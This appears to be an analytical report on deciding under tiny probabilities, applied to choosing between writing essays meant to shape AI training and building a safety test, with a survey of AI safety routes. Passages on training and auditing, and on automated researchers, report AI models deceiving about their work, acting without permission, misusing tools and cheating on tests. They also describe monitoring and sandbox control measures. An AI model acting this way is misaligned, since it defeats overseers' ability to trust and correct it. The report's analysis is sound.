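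But suppose the *n* people in the heads column live in a distant galaxy and will exist whichever option you choose. If we leave them out, A creates *n* people with probability *q*, while B creates a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. It seems absurd to say that B is no better, and the only reason to say so is the existence of people whom nobody here can affect or even contact. Wilkinson makes a similar point about ancient Egypt.

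Kosonen also finds that someone who adds up everyone's well-being and then caps the total can end up choosing prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that in cases like the St Petersburg game, people who maximise expected utility will needlessly end up poor or close to death. His rule fits how most people react to the mugger, and someone following it would refuse the devil's bargains once the chance of success fell low enough.

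The threshold must be far below one in a million, because people sensibly act on risks of that size all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and such failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots practise for them in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, a series of forum posts, argues that almost any rule that dismissed mainstream work on the long-term future would also dismiss seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. That defence doesn't cover the essays, because their chance of one in ten billion is ten thousand times smaller than one in a million, and she could ignore it while still wearing a seatbelt.

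Wherever she puts the threshold, she can get around it by describing a risk differently. Suppose she has an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury each time she crosses a road without looking. With a threshold of one in 100,000, she may ignore the risk of each crossing, but over sixty years of daily crossings the risk is about 16%. She can also divide a one-in-1,000 chance of a flood into a thousand one-in-a-million chances by distinguishing the possible floods finely enough.

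Someone could also exploit her. Suppose that she ignores chances below one in a million, and that she prefers one chance in 1,000 of saving a million lives to saving one life for certain. A trader tells her that she will get her preferred option only if a lottery with odds of one in 10,000 comes up. Before the draw, her chance of saving a million lives is one in ten million, which she ignores, so she pays the trader to switch to a one in 10,000 chance of saving one life. She loses that payment whatever happens, and if the lottery comes up, she pays again to switch back.

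Kosonen considers this kind of money pump a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities. They can avoid it by making a plan before the draw and sticking to it, but then they must sometimes act against what they prefer at the time.

A probability's source may matter more than its size. If counts of asteroids showed that a new telescope had one chance in a trillion of preventing an impact, a person could reasonably use that figure without adjusting it. She has no such counts for the essays, so she has a reason to correct her estimate with a sceptical prior. This would lower the estimate without making her ignore every chance of that size.

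### What a group achieves together

A rule that ignores tiny chances can defeat its own purpose when many people follow it. If a million people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, together they could lower it by one in 10,000, which is well above any sensible threshold. But each person following the rule ignores her own share and does something else, so the group loses a reduction that every member would have considered large enough to count. Kosonen calls this an Each-We Dilemma.

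Kosonen's answer, which she calls Collective Difference-Making, is that people who discount tiny probabilities may still consider what they and others achieve together. Her cautious figure of one in 100,000 for a billion dollars of AI safety spending is then large enough to count, even though a single donor's share of it is far below one in a million.

This argument applies to the essay writer only if other people's efforts add to hers and work in the same direction, and the combined chance passes the threshold. Other people do write about well-behaved AI in the hope that models will learn from it. If each of them has one chance in ten billion, and the chances add up, it would take 10,000 writers to reach one in a million. That many writers is possible, but the developers' own synthetic documents already outweigh anything they could produce, and each new essay probably adds less than the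 one before.

A more private chain has no such group. If her one-in-ten-billion chance depends on a particular engineer reading a particular essay the night before a decision, other people's essays do nothing to raise it. Grouping her with everyone who relies on an improbable story doesn't help, because their stories support different actions and the group could also include everyone who pays Pascal's mugger. The argument fits the test option much better, because other testers look for other faults, developers can combine their reports, and she can find out who the other testers are.

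### Adding uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Two tickets depend on the same coin toss. One pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the other pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket is clearly better, even though it loses if the coin lands heads. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, bases a decision rule on this judgement. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. The $2 ticket dominates the other because both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the $2 ticket gives any chance of $2. Tarsney proposes that a person may choose any option that no other option dominates.

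Taken alone, this permits too much, since it doesn't even require her to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. But Tarsney shows that it requires much more of someone who cares about the total value in the universe, because she is very unsure how much value exists apart from what she does.

Suppose she can do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. For any level of total value, the gamble raises the total to that level if it saves two lives and the rest of the universe falls short by no more than two. It lowers the total below that level if it loses a life and the rest would have reached the level with less than one life to spare. If she is so unsure about the rest that neighbouring totals seem almost equally probable, the rest is about twice as likely to fall in the two-life range as in the one-life range. The gamble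 therefore raises the chance of reaching any given level, so it dominates doing nothing.

With even modest uncertainty, the rule comes close to plain expected value for ordinary choices. Tarsney supposes the chooser is 95% sure that the background total lies within a range of 1,000 lives. One option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Taking it has positive expected value if the smaller chance is above 25%, and it becomes dominant at about 25.2%. If it could save 2,000 lives instead of two, the threshold would be only 0.025% for expected value but about 0.3% for dominance, twelve times as high.

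The choice here is between one life for certain and a small chance of an astronomically large result. The certain life raises the chance of reaching a given level by the probability that the rest of the universe falls short of it by one life or less. That probability is at most roughly 1/*w*, where *w* is the width, in lives, of the narrowest range that contains half the probability for the value of the rest of the universe. The gamble can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than its own probability of success, however large the prize, so it can dominate only if that probability is above roughly 1/*w*.

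Tarsney considers it safe to assume that *w* is at least a billion lives, which puts the threshold at about 10⁻⁹ or lower. If a project's chance of success is well above 10⁻⁹ and its expected value is higher than that of saving one life, the decision-maker has to choose the project. If the chance is nearer 10⁻³⁰, she may save the one life instead, even if the project's expected value is 10²² lives, based on Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives.

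This separates ordinary gambles from absurd ones without a hand-picked threshold. It also relies on a much weaker principle than maximising expected value, since nearly every decision theory forbids dominated options. But it applies only to people who care about the total, including the parts they can't affect, because someone who cares only about the difference she makes has no background uncertainty of this kind. The background must also be independent of her choice.

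*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) objects that the rule gives no ranking when neither option dominates, which the post calls absurd. It would keep stochastic dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Tarsney would answer that two options can both be permissible. The devil's bargains show a drawback of this answer. The last machine doesn't dominate the first, so at least one machine in the sequence doesn't dominate the one before it. This makes the rule timid in Thomas's sense, though it never requires her to refuse that trade.

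### If the future has no expected value

So far this report has assumed that the future is worth exactly ten quadrillion lives. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the future's expected value may be undefined once we account for every size it might have.

The Pasadena game shows how this can happen. Someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that takes one toss, you gain 2. If it takes two, you lose 2, if it takes three, you gain 8/3, and so on, with gains and losses of 2ⁿ/*n* alternating. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

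1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the terms add up to about 0.69. But if you rearrange them, you can get any total you like, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one.

Wilkinson thinks the real future might behave similarly. Life could spread to clusters so far apart that no disaster reaches more than one of them, and each cluster might die out or found another. A year in an average cluster might be good or bad. Enormous futures are improbable in this model, but their probability falls so slowly with size that the good ones contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so the two have no definite sum. This remains true even if good futures are more probable than bad ones. Even a small chance that the model is right leaves the expected value of the whole future undefined, and plain expected value then can't rank saving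 a child above doing nothing.

Wilkinson answers the objection that endless growth is physically impossible by arguing that nobody knows this, and that the model doesn't need a future of infinite size. He sees two ways to solve the problem. One is to use a utility function that flattens for extreme results, which would be an argument for sensitivity to risk. The other, which he prefers, is to strengthen expected value theory so that it can compare such prospects, and he argues that this doesn't require giving up neutrality towards risk. Ignoring sufficiently improbable extremes would also avoid the problem, since what remains has a finite sum.

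This result is especially awkward for the defender of long chains. She relies on tiny chances of vast futures to value her essays at a million lives, but if she takes all such chances seriously, plain expected value may no longer yield a number.

### The essays under each rule

With one chance in ten billion, ten quadrillion lives at stake and a test that certainly saves one life, the rules give these answers:

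| Rule | Choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | The essays, by a million lives to one | The future may have no defined expected value |
| Value with a ceiling | The essays if the ceiling is above about ten billion lives, the test if it is below | Where the ceiling lies, and whether past and distant lives count towards it |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | The test | A lower threshold, or a group of at least 10,000 similar writers |
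| Stochastic dominance | The essays if *w* is well above ten billion lives, either option if it is below | How unsure she is about the rest of the universe |

Tarsney's rule gives a weaker reason not to write the essays than it first seems to. One in ten billion is below his threshold of 10⁻⁹, but he bases that threshold on a billion lives, which he regards as a cautious minimum. The universe contains at least hundreds of billions of galaxies, and nobody knows how many of them hold creatures whose lives matter. If that makes *w* a trillion lives, the threshold falls to about 10⁻¹², and someone who cares about the total has to write the essays.

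She has more reason to distrust the one-in-ten-billion estimate than to trust any of these rules. If the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, a sceptical prior could shrink it by several powers of ten, while she can move a ceiling or a threshold just as far without any evidence.

The comparison also set the test's chance of averting extinction at zero. If that chance is at least one in ten billion, as it is for the essays, and the test also saves a life, the test stochastically dominates the essays and none of the four rules favours writing them.

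## Comparing the chain with more probable routes to safe AI

The essays looked a million times better than the test only because the comparison gave them credit for the distant future and gave the test none. If the person with a free month judges both by the same aim, the size of the future stops mattering. The argument for putting the likeliest routes first has five steps:

1. The essays and the test aim at the same outcome, safe AI.
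2. The expected value of each is the amount by which it raises the probability of that outcome, multiplied by the stakes.
3. The stakes are the same for both, so whichever raises the probability more has the higher expected value.
4. For the same effort, an act that works through an improbable chain usually raises the probability less than one that contributes to a likely route.
5. She should therefore prefer the likely route, unless she has evidence that her chain is an exception.

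If *V* is the stakes and Δ*p* is the change an option makes to the probability of safe AI, the two expected values have the ratio

(Δ*p* of essays × *V*) / (Δ*p* of test × *V*) = Δ*p* of essays / Δ*p* of test

*V* cancels from the comparison, whether it is ten billion lives or ten quadrillion. A critic can't easily dispute the arithmetic, but can deny that the two acts share an aim or that long chains usually do less than shorter ones.

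Because the value of safe AI cancels out of the comparison, most disagreements about decision rules don't affect the ranking either. A ceiling on value means multiplying both probabilities by the same smaller number, which leaves their order unchanged. If safe AI either happens or doesn't, and the two acts differ only in how probable they make it, the act that makes it more probable also stochastically dominates the other. Only a rule that treats tiny probabilities as zero can fail to rank the acts, because it may set both probabilities to zero.

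Other shared factors cancel too. Both of her chains end with a user who orders a system to stop in time to avert a serious harm. If that link is equally probable in both, she can leave it out of the comparison. She can also leave out the chance that humanity has a vast future. Some critics of longtermism object that this chance is the tiny one, and that a high risk of extinction makes it smaller still. The objection is fair when someone compares AI safety with bed nets, but it doesn't affect a choice between two ways of preventing the same catastrophe.

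### Yudkowsky's argument from 2013

*Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, in which Yudkowsky criticised Fermi's ten per cent estimate, also contains a version of this argument. If something has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, he wrote, "there should be something with a larger probability of an equally huge impact".

This is an empirical claim, and it could be false. Yudkowsky supported it with a list of technologies he expected, including advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology, human intelligence enhancement and AI. When several developments each have a fair chance of deciding the future, nobody needs to consider one-in-a-trillion chances. If there were no such developments, tiny chances might be the only ones people had.

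Yudkowsky wrote that people can't justify giving up even a tiny reduction in existential risk for efforts that do nothing to secure a good long-run future. His argument is therefore a reason for her to look for a better way to reduce the risk, not to spend the month gardening.

He also warned that the argument fails for people who discount every large claim out of modesty. If she lowers the probability of each plausible effort because people who hope to save the world are usually wrong, she will have no plausible efforts left. She has to be equally sceptical about the essays and the test.

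In a later addition to the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw nothing wrong with funding a large project that either succeeds or fails, even though each extra dollar will always have only a minute effect on its probability of success. He objected when the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and somebody used the huge payoff to shut down discussion of whether the next unit of effort should go elsewhere. He suggested comparing projects by estimating how much the next unit of effort adds to the probability of an acceptable outcome, rather than how many lives it saves.

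A route's total probability limits what any contributor can add. If a route has a one-in-a-trillion chance of working even if everyone does their part, no one's contribution to it can raise the chance of safe AI by more than that. If 100,000 people working on a more probable route together raise the chance by ten percentage points, they add an average of one in a million each. The next person may add much less, because others have already done the most useful work, but a contribution of that size is at least possible.

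Her essays are harder to place. Tice and colleagues found that training models on text about well-behaved AI systems made them behave better, so such training may well be part of a likely route. But she is unlikely to influence it by publishing twenty essays on the open web. She could instead help a developer decide what its synthetic documents should show.

### Counting long-run effects for every option

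Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in a forum discussion of tiny probabilities that if one act can affect all later generations, so can many others. An election can lead to human extinction, and a child saved from malaria might go on to cause or prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who recommends an option because it has a new and larger kind of consequence should therefore check whether the alternatives have that kind of consequence too. After that check, no option will look astronomically better than the others unless there is overwhelming evidence for it.

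The earlier comparison between the essays and the test broke this rule on purpose. Suppose the test has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, that adds

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives

to the one life it saves this year. The essays would still win if their chance really were one in ten billion, but by a factor of about 100 instead of a million, and she would need evidence for both probabilities.

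Shulman's point doesn't show that all acts are equally good. It is also an objection to comparing the test with teaching children to read while counting the whole future only for the test, since the effects of teaching could reach just as far.

A participant in the same discussion applied similar reasoning to an infinite prize. If every act has some chance of bringing infinite happiness, all acts have the same infinite expected value, and a person might sensibly break the tie by choosing the one most likely to succeed. Handing a wallet to a mugger is unlikely to be the best choice by that standard. So even someone who accepts the mugger's logic has reason to keep the wallet and pursue the prize in a way more likely to work.

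### Better training and auditing

At the end of 2026, at least four routes to safe AI seem more likely than a chain of essays. The most direct is for the leading developers to train their systems to behave well and audit them for misbehaviour before release.

The best recent evidence that this can work is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. These behaviors are close to what the test would measure, so at least one developer has acted on such a result when its own staff obtained it. An outsider's report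 may have less influence.

Audits can also miss serious problems. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved without breaking the rules. Biased reasoning had become less common from one released model to the next, which Anthropic suspected was due to better training, but it still found the most worrying behaviour hard to identify in advance.

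OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it now plans for the possibility that its training will fail. It keeps models under development off the live internet and has teams of its own strongest models try to break out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring. Automated investigators follow up suspicious activity and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

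### AI systems that do alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, breaches of privacy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and some training data, trained the model, tested it and tried again. Anthropic measured how far each method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. It excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities and forbade Claude to copy its own alignment directly into the model.

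Claude improved the scores in all ten cases, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For deception it closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and, according to Anthropic's full report, on a model 4.5 times larger.

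In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions within 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This matters because people may eventually need weaker systems they trust to help align stronger ones they don't. Anthropic had studied a related problem in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where Claude looked for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones.

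These results show that Claude can raise scores on known tests, but higher scores are not enough to make a system safe. A monitoring model found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%, and Anthropic warns that future models may hide their cheating better. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the evidence for the essays doesn't show whether their effects would either.

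Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark (a standard test that produces a score). The person with a free month could build one. If automated researchers can improve whatever people can measure, a good test for stopping in the middle of a task might be worth more than the single correction she hopes for.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on adapting the method to advanced AI.

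OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a system practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.) It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI systems gain unexpected abilities as they grow, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

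By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. In August, it had already kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security. Mowshowitz doubts that safety cases would be enough, but thinks full implementation would be an enormous improvement.

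A safety case depends on its evidence, and managers who want to start a run have a reason to accept weak evidence. Independent tests could make weak evidence harder to accept, provided the developer has to include the results.

### Laws and agreements that slow development

The last of the four routes would give safety work more time. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. He proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them:

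- Developers must assess risks before training and internal use as well as before release.
- Government agencies or authorised third parties test models and can block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days prevents a model from going straight on to build its successor without human involvement.
- Regulators can block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

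Anthropic has taken some smaller steps without waiting for a law. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to research further capability improvements, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its chief executive wants in law. At OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced that OpenAI would push for mandatory national safety requirements.

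Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition leads to bad outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he wrote and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and can't cancel about 80% of it. Those commitments would make a long pause very expensive.

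Unlike the other three routes, this one doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first. But the extra time is useful only if somebody uses it to make systems safer.

### How likely the routes are to be enough

Most published estimates are of the overall outcome, not the chance that one of these routes would be enough. Common Dreams reports that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding extinction and a permanent loss of control this century. One writer asked people working on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%, while her own estimate was perhaps 1%.

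A route adds value only in cases that would have ended badly without it, so these figures don't directly measure a route's value. A 75% chance that things don't go really badly, for example, includes cases in which AI would have turned out safe with little effort and cases in which any one of several routes would have been enough.

Yudkowsky came closer to estimating a single route's chances in an April 2022 essay, which argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment. He gave a plan that looked certain to work, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If a plan in such an untested field seemed at first to have a 40% chance, he put its real chance at zero. He reasoned that surprises are much more likely to hurt a plan than to help it, as when engineers build a new kind of rocket.

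Amodei thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He accepts that carelessness could make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. The main question is whether methods that work on current systems will still work on systems much more capable than people. The automated research doesn't settle this, because a model 4.5 times larger than a small one is still far less capable than a person.

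To choose between the essays and the test, however, she needs only the ratio of two probabilities. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, both options will do less good.

### When one person's chance is tiny on every route

Some critics accept that AI might cause extinction but say that the relevant probability is the chance that one person's work decides whether humanity survives, which is minuscule for most people. If any such chance is too small to act on, likely routes to safe AI seem no better than unlikely ones.

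A single donor could hardly imagine the difference between one chance in ten million of saving humanity and one in a trillion, but it becomes clear when many people act. One participant in a forum debate imagined the world spending $70 billion over twenty years on reducing existential risk, divided into ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of saving humanity, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If each has one chance in a trillion, that probability falls to about one in 100,000.

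The critics also contrast extinction, which either happens or doesn't, with climate change, where each person's efforts can reduce the damage a little. But votes and complaints also make a difference only once there are enough of them, and a small chance of crossing that threshold still has value.

### When the stakes differ

The stakes cancel only if both options aim at the same outcome. MacAskill distinguishes surviving, meaning avoiding a catastrophe that destroys almost all future value, from flourishing, meaning how good the future is if humanity survives. If *S* is the probability of survival and *F* is the quality of the surviving future as a share of the best feasible one, the expected value is *S* × *F*.

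Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as guaranteeing survival.

Someone could use these figures to defend a long chain aimed at better values, such as the one from concern for animals to the values of AI. She should compare small improvements, though, because nobody can solve either problem completely. One more percentage point of *F* adds *S* points of value, and one more percentage point of *S* adds *F* points, so a point of *F* is worth *S* / *F* times as much as a point of *S*.

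| Survival | Quality if humanity survives | Solving quality completely, compared with survival | One percentage point of quality, compared with one of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times as valuable | 8 times as valuable |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times | 99 times |

On these figures, a chain that aims at quality could be about as good as a rival that aims at survival, even if its effect were only a hundredth as large. But it would be much worse if its effect were a million times smaller.

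Other considerations could increase the difference. A world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average and saving it may be worth less. Some futures might also be worse than extinction. MacAskill tentatively thinks suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness, so preventing a terrible future could be worth considerably more than these figures imply.

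MacAskill regards tractability, or how much progress an extra effort can make, as the strongest argument against giving priority to flourishing. He is confident only that flourishing and survival are comparable in importance, not that flourishing should come first. There are also more probable routes to flourishing than a long causal chain. He suggests preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. Someone who wants a better future should compare her chain with these routes. When they share the same aim, the size of the stakes again makes no difference to the comparison.

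### When forecasts of the likely route fail

People have often been wrong about which route was likely. In his essay advising people to look for larger probabilities, Yudkowsky asked whether work on "the Lobian obstacle" would turn out to be an important step, and answered "Possibly". The obstacle concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. An agent that acts only on what it can prove would need to prove that its successor's reasoning is trustworthy, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that it cannot do this in general if both use the same formal system. Over the following decade, the lead went to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and do not need to prove anything about their successors.

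"Possibly" was a modest claim, and some of that research may still prove useful. But the change in direction would have surprised anyone who had planned a career around self-modifying agents. It also gave essays about well-behaved machines a way to influence AI that their writers had not planned, since hardly anyone in 2013 could have predicted that companies would train AI on much of the public web.

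This example is a reason to be less confident in every forecast, including those behind a long chain. Her essays depend on how developers will collect and train on text in later years, while the test needs only one current system to resemble the systems people use this year. A failed forecast therefore tends to weaken the longer chain more, though a test of today's systems may be of little use if AI changes direction again.

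Pessimistic forecasts can be wrong too. In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that if researchers found signs that a system might be planning to deceive its operators, managers would continue because other companies were close behind. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release partly because its tests had found more deception. This is only partial evidence against his prediction, since the company hopes to train the same underlying model further and release later versions. But it suggests the likely routes to safe AI had become somewhat better than he expected.

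### When the likely routes seem doomed

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism might conclude that if better training, automated research and new laws are all bound to fail, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success by another route would be better than nothing.

Yudkowsky answered in the 2022 essay that people who save their hopes by assuming something convenient rarely stop at one assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact and decide that it would also mean certain doom, they assume that it is false too. Suppose someone assumes that alignment is easier than it looks, that the leading companies will cooperate and that governments will act in time. If each assumption has a one in five chance of being true, given the ones before it, she is planning for a world that has a one in 125 chance of being real. Yudkowsky thought that an argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption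 could justify at most one such assumption, ever.

Yudkowsky recommended working in the world as it seems to be, so that people are ready if something unexpectedly goes well. This doesn't rule out projects that will probably fail. The view at MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, was that researchers should choose a project that is unlikely to succeed but would help in the real world over one that is slightly more likely to succeed but would help only if the problem turned out to be easier than it seems.

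Yudkowsky measured progress in the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds counts the same. He called this "dying with dignity". A reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted his measure for the sake of argument but called the phrase depressing and demotivating. In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win a losing game. One reader warned that people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin outs they haven't noticed.

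The odds also show where effort matters most. If the chance of survival is 50%, doubling the odds raises it to about 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points. If it is 0.1%, doubling the odds gains only about 0.1 points. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is nearly hopeless, at 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is evenly balanced, at 50%. The expected gain from doubling the odds is then

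0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16.7 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

About 95% of that comes from the more hopeful case, so she has good reason to work on what would help there. Her calculation still includes the 10%, so she isn't assuming the problem away. In the more hopeful case, ordinary measures such as careful training and auditing are close to succeeding, so even a pessimist may have reason to work on them.

The essays are also a poor choice for someone who thinks the likely routes will fail, because they rely on one of those routes. They can work only if training can give a model lasting good behaviour. If it can't, the essays will fail along with the developers' own methods, while a law that delayed the most powerful systems might still help.

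## Dividing effort between routes, with a worked comparison

One more person can add little even to the route most likely to lead to safe AI. If thousands of researchers already work on training and auditing, they have probably run the most obvious tests, and a newcomer may do more good on a less promising route that hardly anyone has tried. So the person with a free month needs to know how much her month would add to each route, as well as how likely that route is to succeed.

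### Each doubling adds the same amount

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a rule for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest power of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that people solve a problem when their total spending reaches some amount *D*, and get nothing before then. Someone this ignorant can treat *D* as equally likely to fall within any doubling of spending between *x*, the smallest sum that might be enough, and *y*, the largest it might take. The chance that people have solved the problem by the time they have spent *S* is then

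ln(*S*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose solving a problem might cost anywhere from $1 million to $1,024 million. That range contains ten doublings, so each adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling costs $1 million and the last costs $512 million.

The slope of this curve is 1 / (*S* × ln(*y*/*x*)), which is what one more dollar adds. A route may also be hopeless at any price, so the slope needs a probability weight *p*, the chance that the route would work if people put enough into it. If the logarithm is about the same for two routes, it drops out of the comparison and leaves

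*p* / *S*

Suppose one route has a *p* of 0.2 and people have spent $1 billion on it, while another has a *p* of 0.002 and people have spent $1 million. The first scores 0.2 / 10⁹ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the second scores 0.002 / 10⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁹. The second route is a hundred times less likely to work, but the next dollar does ten times as much good there because the route has received a thousandth as much money.

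Keeping the logarithm would reduce that advantage. If either route might take up to $100 billion, and neither has succeeded yet, the relevant term is ln(*y*/*S*), which is 4.6 for the first route and 11.5 for the second. The second route is then only four times as good per dollar. Cotton-Barratt (2014) argues in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* that this term rarely changes an answer by more than a factor of ten or so. This helps because *y* is mostly guesswork.

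Whole fields of research seem to behave similarly. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, points out that drug approvals in the United States have grown roughly linearly with time while the resources behind them grew exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher described the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although drug research may have slowed for other reasons too.

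### How a community would divide its money

If a whole community shares one budget, it should move money towards the route with the highest *p* / *S* until the next dollar does equal good everywhere. At that point *p* / *S* is the same for every route, so each route's share of the total is proportional to its *p*:

*S*ᵢ = *T* × *p*ᵢ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

Here *T* is the total budget. With $1.001 billion to divide between the two routes above, the community would give about $991 million (99%) to the likely one and $9.9 million to the unlikely one. The unlikely route was a bargain only because it had a tenth of that amount. Cotton-Barratt conjectured that a field with many problems of known benefit but unknown difficulty should similarly work on all of them at once, in proportion to their benefits.

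The unlikely route's advantage also disappears quickly, after about $9 million of new donations. If a hundred donors each gave $1 million without consulting one another, spending on the unlikely route would reach $101 million, and the next dollar spent there would do only a tenth as much good as a dollar spent on the likely route. So donors who use the formula need to know how much others are about to give.

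One person's month of work is usually too small to change *S* noticeably, so she has no reason to divide it in these proportions. She should spend it all on the option that gains most from it, apart from any time she spends finding out which option that is.

Funding for the likely routes is growing fast. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that spending on reducing AI risk was between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. If Coefficient Giving's commitments since 2024 were the only money ever spent on this work, a dollar spent at the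 end of 2026 would add about a third as much as one spent at the beginning of that year. The real fall is smaller because others had already spent money on it.

Some funders account for diminishing returns when they divide money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve advisers specified, for each application, how much good each additional dollar would do. The fund then used these curves to simulate different ways of dividing the money. Unlike a single ranking, the curves can show when another dollar for the best applicant would do less good than the first dollar for a weaker one. The fund recommended $34.33 million in total, with listed grants ranging from $15,950 to about $2 million.

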